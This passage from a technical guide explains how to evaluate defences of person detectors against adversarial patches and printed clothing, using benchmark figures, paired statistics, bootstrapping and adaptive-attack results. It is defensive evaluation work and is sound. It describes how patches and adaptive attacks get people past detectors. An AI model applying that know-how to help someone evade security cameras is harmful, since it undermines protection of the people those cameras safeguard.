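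Dividing by a detector's own clean result doesn't help either. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested detectors on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. On the COCO image collection, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on damaged ones, so it kept 50.2% of its performance. Cascade R-CNN scored 40.4 and 20.1 and kept 49.7%. The relative score puts Faster R-CNN slightly ahead, although Cascade R-CNN did better on both kinds of image. Submissions to the benchmark must report the clean, damaged and relative results, but they are ranked by the result on damaged images. An operator has even more reason to rank detectors this way, because the number of people the detector finds is what matters at the gate.

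The changed detector's own drop is still useful for diagnosis, because the residual drop is the sum of the own drop and the clean loss. At the gate, the shirts account for 8 of the remaining 10 points, and the countermeasure's effect on ordinary images accounts for the other 2. If these figures were reversed, stronger protection against patches could recover at most 2 points, and the supplier would do better to work on the clean loss.

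Defensive changes commonly cause some loss of accuracy on clean data. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) studied how models that estimate a quantity such as tyre temperature from other sensors perform when those sensors fail. They tried three ways of making one of the models more robust, and all three made it less accurate when the sensors worked normally.

### A benchmark with clean and attacked results

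The benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in August 2025 has enough data to apply these formulas to real detectors. It covers 11 defences, 11 detectors and 13 methods of making patches. Eight of the methods produced one patch for each detector, and the other five produced six patches altogether, for a total of 94. Zheng and colleagues put each patch into 1,000 photographs from two public collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO, which gave 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person wears the patch.

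The patches were designed against the undefended detectors, so most of the results correspond to the gate operator's test with old shirts. The researchers also ran separate tests with patches designed against the defences.

The main paper reports AP@0.5 for people under hiding attacks, and a supplement reports it for images without patches. The supplement doesn't identify the photographs used for the clean results, but they are probably the same ones used for the attacks, since it describes no other source of test images. This uncertainty matters little if the gap between the clean and attacked scores is 50 points, but it matters more if the gap is 2.

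A bigger problem is that one set of figures in the main table has no label. The table gives the mean and minimum AP over the attacks for each detector with a defence, but only a single figure for the detector without one. These single figures average 30.74 over the 11 detectors. In a separate breakdown of five attacks, Zheng and colleagues report undefended results that average 51.9, while the results with NutNet average 76.5, the same as in the main table. The unlabelled figure is therefore probably the minimum, the AP under the most damaging patch.

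Subtracting the minimum score without a defence from the mean score with one overstates how much any defence helps. For NutNet, this gives an average gain of about 46 points, compared with about 25 in the five-attack breakdown. The 60.1-point narrowing calculated earlier for NAPGuard on YOLOv3 has the same flaw, because the defended score of 88.5 is a mean and the undefended score of 28.4 probably isn't. Using the minimum for both gives a narrowing of 54.2 points.

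### The same defence on two detectors

The next table uses the minimum in both cases. It shows NutNet on YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv7, and DIFFender on YOLOv7.

| AP@0.5 for people | YOLOv3 with NutNet | YOLOv7 with NutNet | YOLOv7 with DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original ($C_0$) | 96.87 | 95.58 | 95.58 |
| Clean, changed ($C_1$) | 93.90 | 87.20 | 84.26 |
| Attacked, original ($A_0$) | 28.40 | 65.14 | 65.14 |
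| Attacked, changed ($A_1$) | 81.18 | 59.34 | 53.07 |
| Original detector's drop | 68.47 | 30.44 | 30.44 |
| Changed detector's own drop | 12.72 | 27.86 | 31.19 |
| Residual drop | 15.69 | 36.24 | 42.51 |
| Narrowing | 52.78 | −5.80 | −12.07 |
| Share closed | 77% | −19% | −40% |

NutNet helps YOLOv3 a great deal. It closes about three quarters of the drop and costs 3 points on clean images. (With the defended mean of 85.42 in place of the minimum, the share would be 83%.)

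On YOLOv7, NutNet lowers AP by 8.38 points on clean images and by 5.80 under attack. The detector's own drop, from clean to attacked AP, therefore shrinks by 2.58 points, so comparing own drops would wrongly make NutNet look like a small success. Using the defended mean of 63.66 would make the error larger, because the own drop would seem to shrink by 6.9 points while AP under attack still fell by 1.48.

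The mean fell with NutNet whether the unlabelled figure of 65.14 is a mean or a minimum. If it is a mean, the mean fell from 65.14 to 63.66. If it is a minimum, the minimum fell from 65.14 to 59.34, and the mean also fell to 63.66, because the undefended mean can't have been below 65.14.

DIFFender does more damage to YOLOv7. With the defended mean of 56.53, AP under attack falls by 8.6 points, while the detector's drop from its own clean AP appears to shrink by 2.7 points. With the minimum, AP under attack falls so far that even this drop grows slightly. Zheng and colleagues had to reconstruct DIFFender from incomplete code, so the developers' version may do better.

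NutNet's results are probably mixed because it tends to mistake background for patches and blank it out. YOLOv3 does so badly against patches that removing them helps it far more than the mistakes hurt it. YOLOv7 resists patches better without a defence, so it has less to gain, and it also loses more on clean images. Other defences do help YOLOv7. NAPGuard raises its minimum AP under attack from 65.14 to 70.48 with no loss on clean images, and PAD raises it to 73.90 but loses 5 points on clean images.

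NutNet has the best average over all 11 detectors, but an operator who put it in front of YOLOv7 would end up with a worse detector than before. The benchmark can help an operator decide which countermeasures to try, but only a test on the operator's own detector can show whether one helps.

### Averages over attacks

Averages over different patches can be just as misleading. The table below shows how many AP points five of the defences gain against each of five attacks.

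| Attack | AP without a defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +36.98 | +42.64 | +11.01 | +31.46 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | +28.37 | +23.79 | +15.57 | +35.75 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +34.47 | +40.47 | +17.70 | +38.43 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +9.67 | +7.78 | −5.97 | +7.02 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +13.36 | +2.78 | +0.85 | +10.09 |

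SAC uses a neural network to mark patches and then removes them. It gains 12.22 points against T-SEA patches but nothing against GNAP patches, which look like a picture of a dog. The area SAC marks overlaps with the real GNAP patches by only 0.07%. Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches differ statistically from other patches, which makes them hard to recognise for a defence that has learned what patches usually look like. SAC's average gain of about 9 points over the five attacks doesn't describe its performance against any of them very well.

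The best defence also depends on the attack. NAPGuard performs best against T-SEA and AdvPatch, NutNet against TC-EGA, and PAD against both natural-looking patches. An operator who knew which patterns were in circulation near the gate could choose a defence to match, but a new pattern could quickly make that choice a poor one.

SAC fails against GNAP, but a detector with SAC still has an AP of 73.47 against GNAP patches and only 48.79 against T-SEA patches, because GNAP patches do much less harm to begin with. The narrowing depends heavily on how much AP the attack took away, so the residual drop should be used instead to judge which attack remains the greater danger.

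Retraining can produce the same reversal. *PBCAT* (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN on attacked images and tested it with patches made against other models. AP rose from 31.7 to 90.9 against T-SEA, a gain of 59.2 points, and from 54.4 to 86.3 against a natural-looking patch, a gain of 31.9. The natural-looking patch was the weaker attack before retraining, but afterwards it left a residual drop 4.6 points larger than T-SEA's.

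### The worst result

An attacker can choose the pattern, so the minimum AP across attacks matters at least as much as the mean. On YOLOv3, LGS and NutNet have almost the same mean AP under attack, 85.12 and 85.42, but their minimums are 61.68 and 81.18. The means alone don't show that one patch gets past LGS much more easily.

The same is true across the whole benchmark. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have overall means of 76.53, 76.12 and 75.94, but their lowest results for any detector and attack are 55.79, 40.99 and 46.93. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the paper by NutNet's developers, reports a much clearer lead. It compared NutNet with four other defences and put its average performance against hiding attacks at over 2.4 times that of existing approaches. The two studies used different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but a multiple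 of an average is of little use to an operator who needs to know how many people the detector will miss.

Averages have a similar effect in image classification. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten classifiers from a public collection of robust models under several mathematical limits on how an attacker may alter an image. The average result across these limits was 11.2 percentage points higher than the worst-case result.

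A minimum taken over whole attacks can still be too optimistic, because different attacks may succeed on different images. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a paper on a software library for testing models, gives an extreme example in which each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different 1% of the images. The highest error rate for any single attack would be 1%, but an attacker who picked the right attack for each image would succeed every time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends that testers find the worst attack for each example and then calculate the success rate. It adds that in practice the result is often very close to that of the single worst attack.

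For the gate, this would matter once the operator had several shirt patterns. If four patterns each hid a different 10% of appearances, the detection rate would be 90% for each pattern but 60% against someone who always wore the best pattern for each appearance. No real attacker could do that perfectly, because people get dressed before they know exactly where they will stand and how the light will fall. But they could keep one shirt for daylight and another for the floodlights. The operator can calculate both figures from the saved results and treat the lower one as a pessimistic bound.

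Brandt and colleagues handle the problem by reporting a worst-case measure next to the averages. The measure is the mildest sensor failure at which a model does no better than a constant guess. A model whose error grows only slowly on average can still reach that point early when one particular sensor fails.

With only one pattern, the gate operator can check whether the changed detector does worse in some scenes than in others. A detection rate of 85% could mean that it finds 170 of 200 wearers at each distance, or 150 at 4 metres and 190 at 10 metres. In the second case, it would miss a quarter of the wearers closest to the gate. Smaller groups give less certain figures, so the operator should break down the results by the distances and lighting conditions already in the test record rather than search every possible subset for a bad one.

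### Why finding the patch isn't enough

Suppliers of countermeasures that remove patches may also report how accurately their product locates the patches. NutNet succeeded with only average accuracy at this, which suggests that the figure is a poor predictor of how well the detector will work.

How accurately a defence locates patches can be only weakly connected to how much AP it recovers. In tests against AdvPatch, Zheng and colleagues measured how well the area each defence marked overlapped with the actual patches. SAC, PAD and NutNet all scored about 21%, but their AP gains were 18.48, 34.47 and 38.43 points. NAPGuard scored 65.18%, about three times as much, but gained only 2 points more than NutNet.

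This is partly because overlap doesn't distinguish between masking too much and masking too little. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. One defence blanks out the whole patch and 3,000 pixels around it, while another blanks out only 250 pixels of the patch. The overlap is 25% in both cases. The first defence removes the patch, and the detector may still recognise the person from the rest of the image. The second leaves three quarters of the patch, which may be enough to hide its wearer. In the benchmark, PAD tends to mark too much and SAC too little.

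A larger patch can improve one measure and worsen the other. The defences located large patches better than small ones, but the detectors found fewer people when the patches were large. A large patch is easier to see, but it also covers more of the person, and blanking it out doesn't restore what was underneath.

Some evaluations still judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested new patches against PAD and NAPGuard, on the INRIA photographs and four collections of driving images. For NAPGuard, it measured only this accuracy. AP@0.5 for patches was 50% lower on the driving images than on INRIA, which suggests weaker protection but doesn't show how many more pedestrians the detector would miss. For PAD, it measured the attack success rate after PAD had processed the images. The rate was 18% on INRIA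 and between 48% and 57% on the driving images, where it was about the same as without PAD or higher. PAD often missed most of the patch there and sometimes blanked out the buildings behind the pedestrians instead.

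## How certain the measured improvement is

The changed detector's detection rate for wearers was 40 percentage points higher than the original's, but another 40 scenes at the same gate would have given a somewhat higher or lower gain. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured gain. If the operator repeated the test many times with fresh scenes, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true gain.

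### Comparing the detectors person by person

Both detectors processed the same frames, so the operator can compare them on every single appearance as well as comparing the two percentages.

| Old shirts | Changed detector finds | Changed detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector finds | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| Original detector misses | 168 | 52 | 220 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

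The gain comes entirely from the 176 people whom only one detector found: (168 − 8)/400 = 40%. The 172 people whom both detectors found and the 52 whom both missed don't affect it.

If the countermeasure made no difference, each of these 176 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either detector, and the split would be close to 88 and 88. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ people found only by the changed detector and $c$ found only by the original, the formula in Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, gives

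$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{168-8}{\sqrt{176}} = 12.1$$

Chance alone produces a value beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so 12.1 leaves no real doubt that the countermeasure helps against these shirts. The operator also wants to know how much it helps. For $n$ appearances, the standard error of the gain, which is its typical random error, is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{112}}{400} = 2.6 \text{ points}$$

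The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 5.2 points, so it runs from about 35 to 45 points.

If the operator had tested each detector on a different group of 400 people, the interval would have been plus or minus 6.0 points instead of 5.2. Narrowing it to 5.2 would have taken about 536 people per detector. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, Miller (2024) explains why testing both detectors on the same people helps. The variance (the squared standard error) of the difference between two results is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the same people are hard for both detectors to find, a sample that happens to include many of them lowers both results, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

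Pairing helps only modestly here because the countermeasure changed the outcome for so many people. It helps more in the clean scenes, where the detectors agree on 380 of the 400 appearances and pairing narrows the interval from ±3.3 points to ±2.2 points.

### Ten people in one scene

These calculations treat the 400 appearances as independent, which they aren't. The ten people in a scene share the same light, distance and camera settings. If floodlights wash out the pattern on the shirts, the countermeasure may recognise it on all ten people or on none, in which case the ten results contain little more information than one.

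A common correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between the gains for two people in the same scene. With ten people per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this multiplies the variance by 3.7 and the standard error by 1.9. The interval widens to about 30 to 50 points, or 10 points either way. The 400 appearances give about as much precision as 108 independent ones.

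The 0.3 is a guess, but some real tests show a similar effect. Miller calculated standard errors for language models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times larger, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, the factors were 1.10 and 3.05, which imply correlations of very roughly 0.1 and 0.5. With those values, the gate camera's interval would be about 7 or 12 points either way. (Miller's factors are for the scores of single models. The correlation between *differences* may be lower, because a scene that is hard for both detectors partly cancels out.)

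Evaluators often overstate how certain a measured improvement is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing, which found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

After the test, the operator no longer needs to guess the correlation. Every scene has ten people, so the operator can calculate one gain per scene and divide the standard deviation of the 40 gains by √40 to get the standard error of the average gain. If the people were independent, the standard deviation would be about 17 points. A standard deviation of 32 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, for grouped test questions, that this method remains valid when some groups are much more uniform than others, whereas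 a formula with a single correlation is then only an approximation.

McNemar's test needs a correction too. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers, using a version of the test by Durkalski and colleagues that first adds up the disagreements within each group. At the gate, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the squared test statistic from 145 to about 24, still far above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the evidence for an improvement would still be very strong.

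With this correction, adding scenes narrows the interval more than adding people to each scene. Doubling the number of people in each of the 40 scenes would narrow it only from 10.0 to 9.5 points either way, while spreading the original 400 appearances over 80 scenes would narrow it to 7.7. Breaking down the results by distance and light leaves only ten scenes in each group, so the interval for each group would be about 20 points either way.

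### Resampling whole scenes

AP has no comparably simple formula because it depends on the ranking of all boxes in all images. Evaluators can instead use the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by drawing new samples from the existing data. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues used it in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* (2013) to compare entries in a series of object recognition competitions. For the gate camera, the procedure is as follows.

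1. For each of the 40 scenes, save the number of people and every box from both detectors, with its score and whether it matched a person.
2. Draw 40 scene numbers at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenes come up two or three times, and about 15 don't come up at all.
3. Pool the boxes and people from the drawn scenes, counting a scene twice if it came up twice. Use the same draw for both detectors.
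4. Calculate the result for each detector and subtract one from the other. For AP, this means ranking all the pooled boxes again and recalculating the area under the curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and sort the differences. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

Scoring both detectors on the same draw of images preserves the pairing. Everingham and colleagues point out that some draws contain harder images than others, so the separate intervals for two methods can overlap even if one method beats the other in every draw.

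They resampled individual images, which is reasonable for unrelated photographs. The gate operator has to resample whole scenes, or the interval will again be too narrow. Studies in other fields also resample whole groups. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* resampled patients. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a study of how the wording of a search term affects detectors, resampled object classes and used the same resampled classes for every method it compared. Because the gate operator filmed 20 scenes at each distance, it makes sense for each resample to draw 20 scenes from each distance.

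The same draws can give an interval for any other result, including false alarms per hour and the residual drop. The interval for the residual drop is harder to calculate by hand because the table above doesn't pair the two runs being compared. If the runs are treated as unrelated, the interval for the 10-point drop is 6 to 14 points, or 2 to 18 with a correlation of 0.3. The bootstrap would probably give a narrower interval because the same groups of people appear in both runs.

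The bootstrap can't account for situations that nobody filmed. If none of the 40 scenes has fog, none of the 10,000 draws has fog either.

### Showing that clean detection is not much worse

In the clean scenes, both detectors find 366 people and both miss 14. The original alone finds 14 others, and the changed detector alone finds 6, so the net loss in these scenes is 8 people, or 2 percentage points. McNemar's test gives $z = 1.79$ and a p-value of 0.07, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 if the detectors were equally good.

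With only 20 disagreements, the p-value depends noticeably on the version of the test. The "exact" version gives 0.12 and the "mid-p" version gives 0.08. Fagerland and colleagues compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios and advised against the exact one, because it is so cautious that it often misses real differences. They recommended the mid-p version, which never exceeded the intended 5% rate of false positives in those scenarios.

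All three values are above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the supplier could truthfully report "no significant loss of accuracy", but that would be weak evidence that the loss is small. If the changed detector really lost 2 points, a test with 400 independent appearances would find a significant loss less than half the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 970 appearances, or about 3,600 with ten people per scene and a correlation of 0.3. A supplier who wanted to report no significant loss could test on very few people.

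A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because the changed detector passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the operator will tolerate. The operator sets the limit in advance and checks whether the whole interval for the loss lies below it. With independent appearances, the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points, where a negative loss is a gain. The changed detector would pass with an illustrative limit of 5 points and fail with a limit of 3. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2, so the detector would fail with either limit. Such a failure leaves open whether the loss is too large, so the operator needs more scenes, about 80 in total for the 5-point limit if the proportions stay the same.

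*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), for example, tested whether cheap systems for marking proofs were no worse than expensive ones, with a tolerance of 5 points. It used 90% intervals because only one end of the interval matters for this question. When it resampled whole mathematical problems instead of individual proofs, every "no worse than" result held. Some secondary findings did not, including the stricter finding that two of the cheap systems were equivalent to an expensive one, meaning within 5 points in either direction.

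A loss can also be statistically significant and acceptable. With ten times as many independent appearances in the same proportions, the interval for the loss would run from 1.3 to 2.7 points. The changed detector would almost certainly be worse in normal use, but the loss would be smaller than either illustrative limit.

### Luck in the attack and in the countermeasure

All these intervals apply only to the one pattern on the old shirts. The program that makes a patch usually starts from random noise and goes through the training images in random order, so a second run produces a different patch. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) ran the same program against YOLOv3 ten times, changing only the random seed, and the attack success rate varied by up to 3.75%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reported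 similar results across four seeds for another attack.

Both experiments were digital, and printing the patches probably adds variation. Changing the seed covers only part of the variation in attacks. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) notes that other settings, such as the range of patch sizes in training, could have produced stronger patches than the ones it tested.

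Making each patch in that paper took about 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. Ten patches would take 35 hours, well within the 200 hours that the gate operator allows the attacker in its test record. The operator should report the result for each pattern, since the worst result again matters most. If the operator can print only a few patterns, it should choose them using separate footage, because the pattern that does best on the 40 test scenes may have done so partly by luck.

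Four or five patterns are too few for a useful statistical test. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) makes this point about its own results, which come from training a small detector four times with each of several methods. Even if all four runs favour the same method, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes six runs that all favour the same method.

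Retraining a detector also involves random choices, so repeating the same adversarial training produces a slightly different model. This doesn't affect the decision about the version the operator tested, because that exact version would go into service. But the supplier can't assume that a model newly trained for the next update will do equally well.

A countermeasure such as DIFFender is random every time it runs. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that this helps an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a random countermeasure exposes a certain wearer on 90% of visits, that wearer has a 65% chance of getting past at least once in ten visits. With a fixed countermeasure, repeating the same attempt would always give the same result. Within a single visit, though, randomness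 may help the operator if a few detections are enough to raise an alert, because the camera records many frames.

Lucas and colleagues argue that developers should remove the randomness where possible, partly because this makes testing simpler. In their experiments on image classifiers, removing it sometimes lowered accuracy under attack. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the random version.

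If a random countermeasure will use fresh noise in service, the operator can average each appearance's results across seeds. Five runs on 400 appearances don't amount to 2,000 independent appearances, since the people and scenes are the same. In an example by Miller with evenly spread difficulty, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of test items.

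Randomness can also make a new attack fail even if the detector is still vulnerable, because the program that optimises the patch gets a different response each time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends fixing the randomness and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty.

For staged scenes, the operator can measure the leftover variation by repeating a test without changing anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model for this purpose. At the gate, the operator could stage the old shirts twice and run the original detector on both sessions. The difference between the two results indicates roughly how large an "improvement" can appear without any countermeasure.

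### Testing again on the same scenes

If the changed detector fails, the supplier will probably submit another version, and then perhaps another. Testing each version on the same 40 scenes saves work but gradually makes the results too favourable.

Part of the problem is that picking the version with the highest measured rate tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose ten versions would each find 85% of wearers in the long run. With a correlation of 0.3 within scenes, the standard error of each measured rate is about 3.4 points. If the errors were independent between versions, the best of the ten would measure about 90% on average, 5 points above its true rate. The real overestimate would be smaller because versions of the same detector tend to find the same people.

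The inflation can be worse if the developers use each result to design the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 traits and a random label of +1 or −1. No rule could predict these labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept only traits that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set because the analyst had used that set to choose the traits. Dwork and colleagues note that the bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. The gate operator's interval would be just as misleading if the supplier had tuned the detector to the test scenes.

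It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes a known worst case for problems with two possible answers, in which the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ versions are tested on $n$ items. For ten versions and 400 independent appearances, the square root is 0.16, so an error of many points is possible in principle. But a developer would have to exploit the scores very effectively to produce an error that large, and the paper finds little concrete evidence of serious overfitting in popular benchmarks with many classes. It shows that having many classes offers some protection, but the gate camera probably can't rely on that because it only has to tell people from everything else.

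The safest remedy is to film new scenes for every version, even if the supplier has never seen the old ones. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, 2018) call new, independent test data the ideal for medical software that developers keep updating. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and giving each one to the developers after use.

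If new scenes are too expensive, the operator can limit what the supplier learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout that compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the test data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a set amount, the developer sees the test result with random noise added. The procedure stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy results. Its guarantees require far more than 40 scenes, but the operator can apply the same principle by telling the supplier only whether a version passed.

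This also makes it easy to correct for repeated tests. Until a version passes, the supplier learns only that each one failed, so the operator can divide the permitted risk of a wrong approval among a fixed number of attempts. For five attempts, this means using 99% intervals instead of 95% ones. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops more efficient procedures for deciding on a series of modifications with a small test set. In its experiments, these procedures protected against overfitting and approved more of the acceptable modifications than existing methods did.

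Each attempt allowed makes the test less sensitive, so *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) concludes that a test set of a given size supports only a limited number of uses. At the gate, the 99% interval for the gain would be 13 points either way instead of 10. An operator who expects to test several versions may therefore be better off filming a second set of scenes at the start and keeping it in reserve.

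## Attacks designed against the changed detector

A program optimised the pattern on the old shirts against the original detector, so the pattern was not fitted to the changed detector's different responses. When the gate camera's changed detector finds 85% of the people in these shirts, that result measures how well it withstands an attack designed for a model the operator would no longer be using.

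In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the countermeasure and runs a new search against the changed detector. This attacker could also just reuse an old shirt, so the detection rate measured with old shirts is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the rate against a well-informed attacker, and the real rate may be much lower.

### Defences that failed against new attacks

The early evidence comes from image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. Attacks on them usually follow the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the classifier towards an error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that had supposedly withstood attackers with full access. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless.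 Some included a step with no usable gradient, some gave random answers, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Images that could fool these classifiers still existed, but the standard attack programs couldn't find them.

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that didn't rely on this effect were both forms of adversarial training.

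A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* called success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and urged developers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences. Most developers soon ran adaptive tests, but these were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had tested adaptively. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

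Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had used an attack that was too complicated to work well. One defence rejected images that failed either of two checks, and its developers had tested it using an attack with four simultaneous aims. Their software also left out a standard step. A simpler attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on one image collection without triggering any rejections.

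When a supplier says it has "tested against adaptive attacks", an operator should ask who designed the attacks and how the designers took the countermeasure into account.

### Clothes made for the defended detector

The clearest evidence on person detection comes from printed clothes. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on the detector Faster R-CNN. They optimised patterns on a computer model of a person, printed them on fabric and had it made into shirts and trousers. One set of clothes targeted the undefended detector, one an adversarially trained version, and one a version with feature clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. A fourth set targeted all three together.

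An attack counted as successful in a frame of the two turning actors if the detector drew no person box with both a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with the true box. The table gives the attack success rate (%) for the undefended detector and five of the nine defences.

| Detector | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for adversarial training | Clothes for feature clipping | Clothes for all three |
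|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| Feature clipping | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the replayed clothes from 96.09% to 5.47%, but clothes made for the adversarially trained detector succeeded 76.56% of the time. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 frames. If so, the number of successful frames rose from 7 to 98. Two actors are too few for a precise estimate, but a 71-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

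Adversarial training still helped. A fair comparison tests each detector against the strongest attack on it. An attacker who picks the best of the four sets of clothes succeeds in 96.09% of frames against the undefended detector and 76.56% against the trained one, a gain of about 20 points for the defence. If both detectors face only the clothes made for the trained one, the trained detector seems 9 points worse than the original, because those clothes work less well on the undefended detector (67.97%). If both face only the clothes made for the undefended detector, the trained detector seems 91 points better.

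LGS (the smoothing method) and IDBD (which looks for image regions with unusually varied pixels) both did fairly well against the replayed clothes. But the clothes made for adversarial training, which nobody had designed with LGS in mind, still hid people from the detector with LGS in 78.91% of frames. With the patch finders SAC and NAPGuard, all four sets of clothes had the same success rates as against the undefended detector, which suggests that these two defences didn't recognise the clothes as an attack.

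These results may still overstate how well most of the defences work. Clothes were designed individually to attack only two of them, adversarial training and feature clipping, because the other seven had already failed in digital tests against a pattern made for the undefended detector. Clothes designed to attack IDBD, for example, might well do better than 69.53%.

### A larger patch

Zhang and colleagues also studied patch size by pasting square patches onto people in photographs and comparing Faster R-CNN with and without feature clipping. The sides of the usual patch are a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box, or about 45 pixels for a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high. The largest patches had sides 1.5 times as long, about 67 pixels in this example, and covered 2.25 times the area.

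Feature clipping seemed to work against patches of the usual size. The undefended detector had an AP of 37.30, while the defended one stayed above 53 even against adaptive patches, which were designed for it. As the patches got larger, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60 against replayed patches but dropped quickly against adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the usual size, the defended detector did no better against adaptive patches than the undefended one did against patches made for it.

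A tester who only enlarged the old patch, or only designed a new patch of the usual size, would have missed this failure and concluded that feature clipping helps.

However, patch size is part of the threat conditions, and the gate operator's test record specifies a pattern of 40 × 50 cm on the chest and back. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that an attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute a defence, although the result may still be useful. The operator should therefore report larger patterns separately and test the original detector with them too. But an attacker could print on the whole shirt, so if a larger pattern defeats the countermeasure, the size limit in the record was probably too small.

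### Three attacks on one countermeasure

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), published in April 2026, is one of the few person-detection defences with several adaptive tests. It separates an image into fine and coarse patterns, blurs any region where one of these is unusually strong, and then runs the detector. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* reports three attacks that ASD's developers tried on it. The first optimised a patch against the whole pipeline. The second also penalised the strong patterns that ASD detects. The third kept the patch's contrast too low for ASD to detect.

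| AP@0.5 for people, Faster R-CNN | ASD alone | ASD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed patch | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Attack on the whole pipeline | 71.68 | 90.04 |
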